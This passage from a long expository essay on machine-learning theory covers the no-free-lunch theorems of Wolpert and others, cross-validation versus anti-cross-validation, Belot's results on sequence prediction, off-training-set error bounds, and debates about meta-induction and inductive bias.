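Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on test errors from a 2003 theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford, which, like the Occam bound, works for any prior fixed in advance. But their prior also has to encode which examples were used for training. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this alone takes about 20,000 bits, which is enough to specify a rule that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. So however small the regret, the limit always allows every test prediction to be wrong.

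In 540 image-recognition networks, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of how much information the parameters contain. In a second set of 99 networks, the correlation was again above 0.9, although three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length. Some of this correlation follows from how the regret is calculated, because a network that predicts later blocks poorly will have a high regret and will usually do poorly on the test set for the same reason.

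## 1992 to 2020: the no-free-lunch theorems

The Occam bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. David Wolpert concluded that if one assumes nothing about how the labels of unseen cases relate to the labels already seen, no learner has an advantage over any other. The proofs need little more than counting. According to Wolpert, the name "no free lunch" came from David Haussler, who had helped to prove the original Occam bound.

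### Three days of breakfast

In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's opening example, a learner guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A learner needs a guess for each of the seven situations it could face (no data yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2^7 = 128 possible learners. All 128 make the same total number of correct guesses across the eight histories.

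| Share of guesses that are wrong | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 |

This is because, for any given learner, each list of the days on which it is wrong determines exactly one history. If day 1 is on the list, the first outcome must be the opposite of the learner's first guess; otherwise it must match. That outcome determines the second guess, and the list then determines whether the second outcome matches it. The third outcome follows in the same way. One list is empty, three contain one day, three contain two days and one contains all three.

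For example, a learner that first guesses T and then always predicts the previous day's result is perfect on TTT and wrong every day on NTN. A learner that first guesses T and then always predicts a change is perfect on TNT and wrong every day on NNN. The argument works for any number of days. Over 100 days, every learner makes 30 mistakes or fewer in about 0.004 percent of the possible histories and averages exactly 50 mistakes across all of them.

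### The theorem for unseen cases

In classification the learner also knows some features of each case. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether a bowl is hot, bright and smelly, again allow eight kinds of bowl and 256 rules. If the learner has tasted six kinds, four rules remain. Whatever it predicts for the other two kinds, it is right about both under one rule, about one under two rules, and about neither under the fourth.

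The general result concerns off-training-set error, the error rate on cases that did not occur in the training data. Every learner's expected off-training-set error is exactly one half when averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labeling the cases. This holds for any distribution of cases and any number of training examples smaller than the number of possible cases.

The proof starts with one training set and one unseen case x. The training set determines the learner's prediction for x. Of all the labelings that agree with the training set, half give x one label and half give it the other, so the average error on x is one half. This holds for every unseen case and every training set, so the overall average error is also one half.

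Wolpert published an early version of the no-free-lunch theorems in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992). He concluded that reasoning alone cannot establish any link between how well a hypothesis fits the training set and how well it does elsewhere. Schaffer, in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), described the result as a conservation law, because any success in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of failure in others. The best-known version is in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Wolpert and Macready proved similar theorems for algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

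The theorem also covers noisy labels, where the same kind of bowl is sometimes tasty and sometimes not. Each case x has its own probability of being tasty, and the uniform average lets these probabilities range independently over all values from 0 to 1. The labels of other cases carry no information about x, so the average error on an unseen case is still one half. But if x was tasty once, its average chance of being tasty the next time is 2/3, as in Laplace's rule of succession. A learner that remembers labels can therefore beat chance on cases it has seen before, and the theorem holds only because it excludes them. Most of learning theory counts all cases, and it is disputed whether Wolpert's measure, which counts only unseen ones, is better.

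Ebtekar and colleagues state the noise-free result for any number of labels. If there are k possible labels and the learner has seen m of n cases, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular label to a particular unseen case. In their example, the cases and the labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 18. The learner has seen that an unknown function f has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0).

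The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the data equally well, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. Most people would guess the first. A preference for small classes of hypotheses doesn't decide between them, because the first belongs to the class ax + b and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and both classes have 361 members. Nobody would think of the second class before seeing the data, but that is because people already prefer some functions to others.

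Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that a learner can't get that preference from experience with earlier problems, because each whole problem can be treated as a single case whose label is the correct rule. Suppose a learner has found the exact rule for oatmeal in 1,000 countries. If all combinations of rules are possible, each of the 256 rules remains equally common for country 1,001. They make the same point about evolution with a population of creatures that each compute some function from the numbers 0 to 18 and survive each day's test only if they answer correctly. If the first generation contains all functions equally, those that survive three tests have a one in 19 chance of surviving a fourth, the same as creatures that were never tested.

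Wolpert did not believe that all problems are equally common in the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, presents the uniform average as a tool for studying other distributions. A learner's expected performance is determined by how well the learner is aligned with the probabilities of the possible targets, where a target is the true rule. In the simplest case this is

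Σ (score on f) × P(f), summed over all targets f.

The scores depend only on the learner, and the probabilities P(f) depend only on the world. If P is uniform, the sum is the same for every learner. If P is not uniform, some learners do better, but anyone who recommends one has to say more about P than that it is not uniform. Critics replied early on that learning is impossible in a world with a uniform P, so a tie between learners there has little significance.

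### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, or testing on held-back data. He imagines two scientists with the same list of favorite methods. Scientist A runs cross-validation and uses the method with the lowest error. Scientist B runs the same tests but uses the method with the highest error, a procedure Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Both scientists follow a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, so both count as learners and the theorem applies to them.

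For binary labels and a given training set, one can prove the tie by pairing targets. A and B make the same mistakes on the unseen cases where they agree, and exactly one of them is right on each unseen case where they disagree. If a target fits the training set, reversing its labels on the unseen cases where A and B disagree gives another target that fits, and A and B swap their numbers of mistakes. Every target on which A makes fewer mistakes is therefore paired with one on which B makes fewer by the same margin.

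Suppose the two methods on the list are "always predict tasty" and "never predict tasty", and none of the six bowls tried so far was tasty. Scientist A predicts that the last two kinds will not be tasty, and scientist B predicts that they will. If both kinds are tasty or neither is, one scientist is completely right and the other completely wrong. If only one is tasty, each scientist makes one mistake.

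When results are also averaged over training sets, two learners' total margins of victory across targets must still be equal, but they can win on different numbers of targets. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that cross-validation may have better minimax properties than anti-cross-validation, meaning that its worst defeats may be smaller. It could then lose slightly on many targets and win by a lot on a few.

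Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He describes testing on new data as a formalization of the scientific method. He admits that it is difficult to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation, although the theorem guarantees that such targets exist. He argues that scientists who use cross-validation rely on some assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has managed to write it down. Hardly anyone disputes testing on held-out data, though people do argue about whether to favor smooth functions or short programs.

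Wolpert also argued that one can't infer that the off-training-set error is probably low, even when the hypothesis class has a small VC dimension, the training set is large and the selected hypothesis makes few mistakes on it. The guarantees of learning theory apply before anyone draws the sample. They don't give the probability that the true error is high once the training error has turned out low, which depends on how often good hypotheses are available.

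Suppose a fair coin determines the label of every case. A hypothesis chosen in advance then has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−17) of being right on at least 90 of 100 training cases. The learning-theory guarantee is correct, because such a misleadingly low training error is extremely rare. But when it happens, the expected error on unseen cases is still one half. Wolpert objects that the usual proofs condition on the unknown target and average over possible training sets, although the learner knows the training set and not the target.

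### The same count in bits

The same kind of counting explains why hardly any sequences of coin tosses can be compressed much. Suppose a prefix code shortens N of the 2^n strings of n bits by at least c bits each, to at most n − c bits. Each of these codewords adds at least 2^(−(n−c)) to a sum that Kraft's inequality limits to 1. So N is at most 2^(n−c), a fraction 2^(−c) of all the strings.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the limit as 2^(1−c). The factor of two arises because they count all programs of up to n − c bits, including those that are the beginning of longer programs.

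If a forecaster gives a sequence 2^c times the probability that a fair coin gives it, the forecaster saves c bits on that sequence. The limit on compression therefore also applies to prediction. No forecaster can beat the fair coin by ten bits on more than one sequence in 1,024, and a learner that predicts some sequences well has to predict others badly.

Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem for classifiers that give probabilities. Such a classifier can be used in a two-part code for the labels of a data set. If the labels are random, the code is very unlikely to be much shorter than the labels themselves, so the classifier is very unlikely to save many more bits on the labels than its own description takes up. With a million random yes-or-no labels and a 10,000-bit classifier, there is a 99 percent probability that the savings are at most about 10,030 bits, or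 about 1 percent of the labels' original length, apart from a small constant that depends on the programming language.

Wolpert's theorem covers only unseen cases, but this limit also applies to the classifier's training data. A classifier can fit random labels well only if its description is long enough to contain most of them.

### Log loss breaks the tie

Whether learners tie depends on the loss function, which measures their mistakes. Wolpert's theorem uses 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, gives the exact condition. A loss function is homogeneous if, for each possible loss, the number of outcomes that produce it is the same for every prediction. With two labels, 0/1 loss is homogeneous because every prediction is wrong for one outcome and right for the other. A loss function is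 weakly homogeneous if only the sum of the losses over all outcomes is the same for every prediction, and learners still tie on average in that case.

If a learner assigns probability p to the next symbol being 1, its absolute loss is the distance between p and the outcome, which is 1 − p after a 1 and p after a 0. These two losses add up to 1 whatever p is, so absolute loss is weakly homogeneous, unlike squared loss and log loss. The table gives the average loss over the two outcomes, which equals the loss at each step averaged uniformly over all sequences.

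| Forecast for 1 | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |

Under log loss, then, the learners do not tie, because the predictor that always assigns probability one half to the next bit has a strictly lower uniform average loss than every other predictor. This also follows from Shannon's theorem on entropy. The average loss over all sequences of n bits equals the expected loss on a sequence drawn by tossing a fair coin n times. The entropy of n tosses is n bits, so no predictor can have an average loss below n bits, and only the fair-coin predictor achieves exactly n.

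Wolpert knew that the tie fails for squared loss, and *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) deals with distinctions of this kind. These distinctions do not favor learning, because the average loss depends only on how far the forecast is from one half. A forecast of 0.1 has the same average loss as a forecast of 0.9, so a learner that expects another 1 after a long run of 1s ties with a learner that expects a 0 with equal confidence. Wolpert made a similar point by showing that, on average, any algorithm does no better than a "randomized" version of itself.

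The difference matters for minimum description length and Solomonoff induction, which both use log loss. On the uniform average, they do worse than the fair coin, but they may lose very little by trying to learn. Laplace's rule takes an average of 102.3 bits over all sequences of 100 tosses, 2.3 bits more than the fair coin. On 100 heads in a row, it saves more than 93 bits compared with the fair coin.

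A learner can limit its loss further by giving half of its prior weight to the fair coin. By the regret bound, it then loses at most one bit more than the fair coin on any sequence. It can still save nearly all the bits on a sequence that another member of its mixture predicts perfectly. Such large savings are possible because they occur on so few sequences that the offsetting loss, spread over all the others, can be small.

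A learner that must name a label cannot hedge in this way under 0/1 loss. If it makes only 20 mistakes in one history of 100 days, there is another in which it makes 80, because we can swap the days on which it is wrong with those on which it is right. The claim that "all learners are equal on average" is therefore true for yes-or-no guesses but false for code lengths.

### A hard problem for every learner

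Textbooks on statistical learning theory also use the name "no-free-lunch theorem" for a result that does not depend on a uniform average over problems. For every learner and every sample size, there is a distribution on which that learner does badly and another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarize the theorem as showing that no learner is universal, if a learner is a function from data alone to predictions.

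*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for a set of 2m equally likely cases, from which the learner gets m examples. The learner sees at most half of the cases. Averaged over all labelings, its error on the unseen cases is one half, so its average error over the whole set is at least one quarter. At least one labeling must therefore give an expected error of at least one quarter. The uniform average is used only to show that such a labeling exists, so the result holds however rare or common that labeling is.

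This expected error is not due to a few unlucky samples. If q is the probability that the learner's error is 10 percent or more, the expected error is at most q + 0.1(1 − q). Since the expected error is at least 0.25, q is at least 1/6. The true figures are usually worse, because some examples occur more than once. In a large set, about 61 percent of the cases remain unseen, so the average error is about 30 percent.

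The successful rival can ignore the data and always give the correct labeling. A more ordinary rival would also succeed, such as one that selects the best-fitting rule from a small class that happens to contain the right one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that the first learner therefore fails because it has the wrong inductive bias for the problem, not because the problem is unlearnable.

The theorem measures error over all cases, not only those outside the training set. It also shows why learning requires a finite VC dimension. If a class of hypotheses can label some set of 2m cases in every possible way, the same argument applies within the class, and m examples are not enough to guarantee a low error. If the class has an infinite VC dimension, no finite number of examples is enough.

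### Belot's results for sequences

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), Belot returns to the problem of predicting an infinite binary sequence one bit at a time. He calls his theorems "absolute" because he does not assign probabilities to the possible sequences. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and Belot compares how common failures and successes are.

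Here, a learner succeeds on an infinite sequence of bits if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting it. After the last mistake, the learner's own predictions generate the rest of the sequence, so the bits up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each learner succeeds on only countably many sequences. Since the set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, every learner, computable or not, fails on incomparably more sequences than it succeeds on.

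Belot then lets the learner make infinitely many mistakes, as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero. A learner that always predicts 1 now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, such as those in which every bit is 1 except possibly bits 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Counting can no longer separate successes from failures, so Belot uses a notion of size from topology, in which small sets are called meagre.

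Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence, taking turns to add a finite string of any length. The first player wants the sequence to belong to a certain set, and the second wants to keep it out. The set is meagre if and only if the second player has a strategy that always wins. If the set consists of the sequences on which a given learner succeeds, the second player can double the length of the string on each turn, choosing every new bit to contradict the learner's prediction. After each of these turns, at least half of the learner's predictions have been wrong, so the share of wrong predictions cannot tend to zero, whatever the first player does.

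Meagre sets are small in one sense but can be large in another. The sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half also form a meagre set, because the second player can always add a long run of heads. Yet tossing a fair coin forever produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot avoids choosing a probability distribution, but his conclusion that failure is far more common than success still depends on how he measures size.

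His comparisons between learners do not have this weakness. Under either standard, every learner has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. Every learner also has a rival that succeeds wherever the original does and on further sequences. Under the stricter standard, one can build this rival from the original learner and a list of additional sequences. The rival follows the original until a prediction is wrong, then switches to the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far, and switches back after the next mistake. On any sequence that the original learns or that is on the list, one of the two methods eventually stops making mistakes, and the rival then stays with it.

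This result contradicts the idea that all learners are equivalent. In Belot's setting, some learners are strictly better than others, but none is the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the claim that all learners are equivalent depends on the uniform average, while the claim that no learner is universal does not.

If both the learner and the sequence must be computable, the successes and the failures are each countable, and ordinary topology does not distinguish their sizes either. Belot uses a computational version of meagreness to show that the successes are still the smaller set. He also proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities when the data come from an unknown random source.

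### Why nearest neighbors still converge

In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. The k-nearest-neighbor method labels a new case by a majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. Suppose the features are numbers, and k grows without limit as the number of examples n grows, but more slowly than n (for example, k could be about √n). Stone showed that the method's error rate then approaches the lowest rate any classifier can achieve, whatever distribution the examples come from. Statisticians call such a method universally consistent.

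Both results can be true because they fix the distribution and the number of examples in different orders. Stone's theorem fixes the distribution first, and the learner then gets as many examples as it needs. In the finite-sample theorem the number of examples is fixed first, and for any such number there is a distribution that requires more.

Suppose there are a billion equally likely cases, each with a fixed label chosen by coin toss. After a million examples, a learner has seen at most 0.1 percent of the cases, so its average error is at least 49.95 percent. The k-nearest-neighbor method will learn this distribution too, once it has seen nearly every case many times. If k grows slowly enough, this takes tens of billions of examples.

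Wolpert's theorem holds at every stage, so the expected error on unseen cases stays at one half. The total error falls only because the learner meets unseen cases less and less often. On a finite set of cases, a learner can therefore be universally consistent by remembering what it has seen, without ever predicting a new case better than chance.

Features that vary continuously need a different explanation, because the same case may never occur twice. The inductive bias of the nearest-neighbor method is that similar cases tend to have the same label. For any distribution over a fixed number of numerical features, this becomes true for almost all cases if "similar" means close enough. That is a mathematical fact about such distributions rather than an assumption about nature. But cases may need to be far closer together than neighboring examples are in any data set people could collect.

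Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that for any classification method and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the method's expected error is as close to one half as one likes, even though a perfect classifier exists. Also, for any method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method improves more slowly than that as it sees more examples.

Any guarantee of how fast a learner improves therefore requires an assumption about the distribution. A common one is that the probability of a label changes only gradually as the features change. Under this assumption, the usual guarantee for nearest neighbors with d features and n examples is that the error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten features, halving this bound takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as many examples.

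## 1995 to 2026: what the theorems leave possible

Critics of the no-free-lunch theorems accept the proofs. They object to the uniform average over targets and to the way Wolpert measures error, and some also deny that a learning method should have to work from data alone.

### The uniform average

Rao, Gordon and Spears published an early reply in 1995, *For every generalization action, is there really an equal and opposite reaction?* They showed that Schaffer's conservation law amounts to the trivial claim that any prediction for an unseen case is wrong half the time if both labels count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the paper as calling a uniform distribution over targets "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Schurz makes a similar point about infinite sequences of bits. The uniform distribution gives probability 1 to the sequences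 that no computer can generate, so anyone who adopts it is certain in advance that there is no computable pattern to find.

Learners can also tie under some distributions that are not uniform. Suppose that an even number of the eight kinds of oatmeal are always tasty, and that all 128 such rules are equally likely. After tasting six kinds, a learner knows whether the last two have the same label, but each is still tasty with probability one half, so every learner has an expected error of one half on those two. After tasting the seventh kind, a learner can work out the eighth. Rao and colleagues found that learners tie only under distributions that keep a certain symmetry, so one can still suspect that the theorems describe worlds unfavorable to learning.

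Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform average only to compare learners, and that a critic who rejects it still has to propose another distribution. He proved a second theorem that averages over all possible priors on targets instead of over the targets themselves. Any two learners again tie on average, and he concludes that, loosely speaking, as many priors favor one learner as favor the other.

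The proof of the second theorem uses symmetry. With two targets, for example, a prior of 0.9 and 0.1 is balanced by one of 0.1 and 0.9, so each target has an average weight of one half. Because a learner's expected error is a sum over targets weighted by the prior, averaging it over all priors gives the same number as using the uniform prior. The second theorem therefore adds little to the first. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that one can ask why all priors should count equally, just as one can ask why all targets should.

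Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question what a probability distribution over learning problems would mean. If it expresses someone's beliefs, philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that a uniform distribution is the neutral choice. If it describes physical chances, which seems to be Wolpert's view, he would have to explain where those chances come from. Wolpert thinks that people who use a learning method have to show that the true prior suits it, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that he has to defend the uniform average first. Their argument is stronger, but showing that the uniform average is unjustified does not justify any other prior.

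### A limit on how evenly the cases are spread

The textbook version of the theorem constructs its hard problem from a set of equally likely cases, at least twice as many as the training examples. In real data, some cases are much more common than others. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, replaced this uniform distribution over cases with a limit on Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For a distribution Q and a number α from 0 up to but not including 1, it is

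H = (1/(1 − α)) × ln Σ Q(x)^α, summed over all cases x that can occur.

At α = 1, Shannon's entropy replaces it. The quantity e^H is an effective number of cases. It equals N for every α if N cases are equally likely. Suppose one case has probability 1/2 and a million others share the other half equally. Then e^H is 1,000,001 at α = 0, about 501,000 at α = 1/2, and 2,000 at α = 1.

Suzuki and Wang show that for any learner and any number n of training examples, there is a problem with an effective number of cases of at most 2n on which the learner's expected error is at least one quarter. To prove this, they choose 2n cases, make them equally likely, give all other cases zero probability and apply the textbook theorem. The worst case is therefore still a uniform distribution, but over a smaller set of cases. The new theorem also does not address Rao and colleagues' objection, because it limits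 how the cases are distributed and they were objecting to an assumption about the labels.

Suzuki and Wang also prove a guarantee in the opposite direction for every deterministic method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, however many parameters it has. With enough examples, the true error is unlikely to exceed the training error by much, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to e^H. Replacing the labels with random ones chosen from k options multiplies e^H by k, which is consistent with the observation that networks trained on random labels do badly on new data.

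However, the guarantee is mostly about remembering cases the learner has already seen. For 1,000 equally likely cases and ten million examples, their formula gives a margin of about 0.13 at 95 percent confidence, and by then the learner has seen each case about 10,000 times. It is also hard to check whether the guarantee applies because, as Suzuki and Wang note, estimating the entropy reliably takes at least as much data as learning successfully.

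### Counting only unseen cases

Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected that Wolpert's error measure makes the test depend on the training set, because it leaves out every case the learner has studied. If the distribution of test cases is instead the same for all training sets, the no-free-lunch theorem applies only when no test case could have appeared in training. Baxter compared this to training a neural network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces. Having a huge number of possible cases does not meet the condition, because a training case could still appear in the test, even if it rarely does.

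The distinction is correct, but it hardly changes the numbers. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, each case has 40 yes-or-no features, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible cases, all equally likely. After a million examples, the probability that the learner has already seen the next case is less than one in a million. Averaged uniformly over targets, the learner's ordinary error, which counts all cases, is therefore still within one in a million of one half.

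When the two error rates are close, guarantees about ordinary error also carry over to unseen cases. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, found a way to limit the difference without knowing the distribution. Let p be the probability that a new case already occurs in the training set. Then

ordinary error = p × (error on seen cases) + (1 − p) × (error on unseen cases).

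The ordinary error therefore differs from the error on unseen cases by p times the difference between the two rates on the right. Those rates can differ by at most 1, so the two errors differ by at most p.

The learner cannot calculate p, but it can count how many of its examples repeat earlier cases. A training set of n examples contains at most n different cases, so p is at most the total probability of the n most common cases. If that total were large, many of the examples would fall among those n cases, and some would probably repeat others, for the same reason that two people in a group of 30 probably share a birthday. A small number of repeats is therefore evidence that p is small.

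Roos and colleagues applied this to data sets from a public collection for testing learning methods. One, Abalone, has 4,177 examples and no repeats. If the 4,177 most common cases had a total probability of 0.0383, about 160 examples would fall among them, and the chance that all of these were different would be at most about 5 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, the two error rates differ by at most 0.0383. The table gives the limit for Abalone and six other data sets.

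| Data set | Examples | Repeats | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 |
| Housing | 506 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 0.351 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.650 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.0 |

The limit is useless for the last data set because it is at least 1, and two error rates can never differ by more than 1. About a third of the examples in that data set are repeats. The limit was above 0.5 for four of the 17 data sets tested.

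The limit holds for all hypotheses at once, so we can add it to any guarantee about ordinary error. The Occam bound limited the 1,000-bit classifier's error to about 24 percent. If the 10,000 training examples contain no repeats, its error on unseen cases is at most about 26 percent, with a combined confidence of 90 percent.

Wolpert argues that such guarantees do not justify preferring one learner to another, however large the set of possible cases, because they average over training sets instead of starting from the one the learner has. Roos and colleagues show that learning theory can deal with unseen cases, which Wolpert had doubted, and that the choice of error measure often matters little in practice. They do not answer his objection about averaging, which applies to ordinary error in much the same way.

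### Methods that take a model as an input

In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner receives only data, so it must have a fixed inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard learning methods also take a model as input. Bayesian inference needs a prior, and a method that minimizes training error needs a class of hypotheses. Minimum description length also needs such an input, because the user has to supply a class of models before there are any code lengths to compare. One can then ask how well a method uses the model it receives.

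They take this approach partly from the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to Hume. Sober accepts that every inference from experience relies on some assumption, but denies that all must rely on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor predicting the course of an illness and an astronomer predicting an eclipse need different assumptions, and each can discuss their own without first settling whether nature as a whole is uniform.

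Relative to a model, some methods are better than others. Suppose a user has 1,000 classification rules and 10,000 examples, all from the same source. Whatever the source, picking the rule with the lowest training error gives an expected true error within 1.9 percentage points of the best rule's. Picking the rule with the highest training error gives an expected true error within 1.9 points of the worst rule's. The second method can therefore have the lower expected error only if the best and worst rules differ by less than four points in true error.

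This also explains how the guarantee can hold even though the two methods tie under Wolpert's uniform average. Under that average, both methods have an ordinary error of about one half when repeats are rare, so even the best of the 1,000 rules has an average error of at least 48 percent, and the worst has at most 52 percent. The methods tie because the uniform average makes any such class of rules almost useless.

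Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In a simple version, the user trains 1,000 methods on half of the 10,000 examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. The chosen method's expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best of the 1,000, while anti-cross-validation chooses a method close to the worst.

Anti-cross-validation can still beat cross-validation. Suppose that exactly four of the eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty, and that a learner has tried six kinds, including all four tasty ones. It can choose between a method that predicts the more common label and one that predicts the less common label. When the learner leaves out each bowl in turn, the first method is right four times out of six, so cross-validation selects it and wrongly predicts that the last two kinds are tasty. Anti-cross-validation selects the second method and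 gets both right. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, proves that for these two methods there is always some prior under which anti-cross-validation does better than guessing and cross-validation does worse.

In this example, anti-cross-validation wins because the learner has used up the tasty kinds, and that advantage almost disappears in a larger set. Suppose there are a billion kinds, half of them tasty, and the learner has tried 10,000 and found 5,100 tasty. "Not tasty" is still the better guess for the rest, but it is right only 50.00001 percent of the time.

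Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a guarantee relative to a model does not justify the model. If the user defends the model with earlier evidence, the inference from that evidence also relied on assumptions, which need defending in turn. They accept that this regress leads to Hume's original problem, which they do not claim to solve. They also concede that their guarantees assume new cases come from the same source as old ones, and that for some methods it is hard to separate the model from the method. Neural networks, for example, can represent almost any function, so the training procedure must supply part of the bias.

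The reply therefore works best for a statistician who already knows something about the field.

### Competing with every accessible method

Schurz hopes to justify induction without choosing a model first. His forecaster, the meta-inductivist, keeps a record of how well several other methods have done and combines their predictions into its own. A method can be a statistical model or a fortune teller, as long as it is accessible, meaning that the forecaster can see its predictions in time to use them.

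Simply copying the method with the best record so far is risky. Two methods may take turns being right, so that each one fails whenever the forecaster copies it. The forecaster is then wrong every day, while each method is right half the time. Schurz's preferred forecasters use a weighted average of the predictions, with more weight on the more successful methods. Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1990s under the name of prediction with expert advice. Under absolute loss, a suitable weighting of K methods loses at most

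√(n ln K / 2)

more over n days than the best of them, whatever happens. For ten methods and 10,000 days, this is about 107, or 0.011 per day.

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz argues that this kind of guarantee justifies induction because it requires no assumptions about the world. In the long run, the forecaster will do nearly as well as any accessible method, so using it is reasonable. The forecaster now gives ordinary induction the most weight because induction has had the best record so far.

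Wolpert replies that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to this forecaster too. The two results are compatible. Suppose the available methods over 100 days of oatmeal are "always predict tasty" and "never predict tasty". The weighted forecaster loses at most 5.9 more than the better of the two, whereas "always predict tasty" can lose 100 more than the other. The forecaster avoids falling far behind the better method but falls slightly behind it in many histories. Averaged over all possible histories, the forecaster and "always predict tasty" both lose exactly 50.

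Wolpert calls such differences "head-to-head" distinctions. He accepts that they are real but denies that they are a reason to prefer the forecaster, because only expected loss matters under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory. That is a good answer to someone who believes all histories are equally likely. But someone with no prior over histories cannot calculate an expected loss, and it seems sensible for them to want a small regret in the worst case.

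His practical objections are harder to answer. Scientists do not revise their theories after every observation, and they usually consider only a few theories at a time, so the guarantee is weak when applied to real science. It also covers only one kind of induction, in which a forecaster repeatedly predicts the next item and then learns the outcome. As with the choice between 1,024 codes, the guarantee does not help if all the available methods are bad.

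Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about priors. Schurz favors a prior that is uniform over frequencies. For ten tosses of a coin, this prior gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11, as Laplace's rule does, and the forecaster can learn from the tosses. A prior that is uniform over patterns gives ten heads a probability of only 1/1,024 and makes learning impossible. Wolpert objects that statistical physics uses uniform distributions over patterns, such as the joint states of many magnetic spins, and that thousands of experiments support this practice. However, physicists apply these distributions to systems whose laws they already know, often with a fixed total energy, so the success of the practice is weak evidence about which prior to use when the laws are unknown.

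### Learning the bias from past problems

People often defend an inductive bias by pointing out that it has worked before. Rao and colleagues hoped that further tests of physical theories might eventually lead to a reasonable estimate of the true distribution over targets. The argument of Ebtekar and colleagues about oatmeal in 1,000 countries is an example of their "meta" no-free-lunch theorem, by which such experience cannot be the original source of a bias. Suppose there are N problems, each with n cases and k possible labels, and the learner already knows the complete solutions to m of them. Then

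k^((N−m)n)

combinations of solutions to the remaining problems are possible, and exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them contain any particular solution to the next problem.

Wolpert gives an example with two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search algorithm for every problem. Smith's choices have done better most of the time. One observer predicts that this will continue, and another predicts that Jones will do better from now on. The two observers are right equally often, averaged over all the ways the remaining comparisons could turn out. This is true even if Jones always picks random search.

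The meta theorem counts all combinations of problems equally, so the objection of Rao and colleagues applies to it too. Experience with earlier problems may still be useful, but the theorem shows that a learner needs some bias before it can use that experience, though this initial bias can be quite weak.

In the example of the countries, suppose the learner gives half its prior weight to the hypothesis that a single feature determines the taste in every country, with six equally likely rules such as "tasty if hot" or "tasty if cold". The other half goes to the hypothesis that all 256 rules are equally likely in each country. If the first country has a single-feature rule, the odds in favor of the first hypothesis rise to about 43 to 1. A second such country raises them to about 1,820 to 1. By the regret bound, this learner never loses more than one bit compared with one that treats all rules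 alike, but it had to begin with those six rules rather than another six.

Schurz's forecaster has a similar limitation, because it can learn only from the methods it can access. Ebtekar and colleagues adopt his idea of accessibility and extend it to all computer programs. They see no point in comparing a learner with a method nobody could have used, such as one that already contains next year's sports results. In their version, a method is accessible if a short program can describe it using the information already available, which leads back to the universal prior.

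## 2003 to 2026: a preference for short programs as a universal assumption

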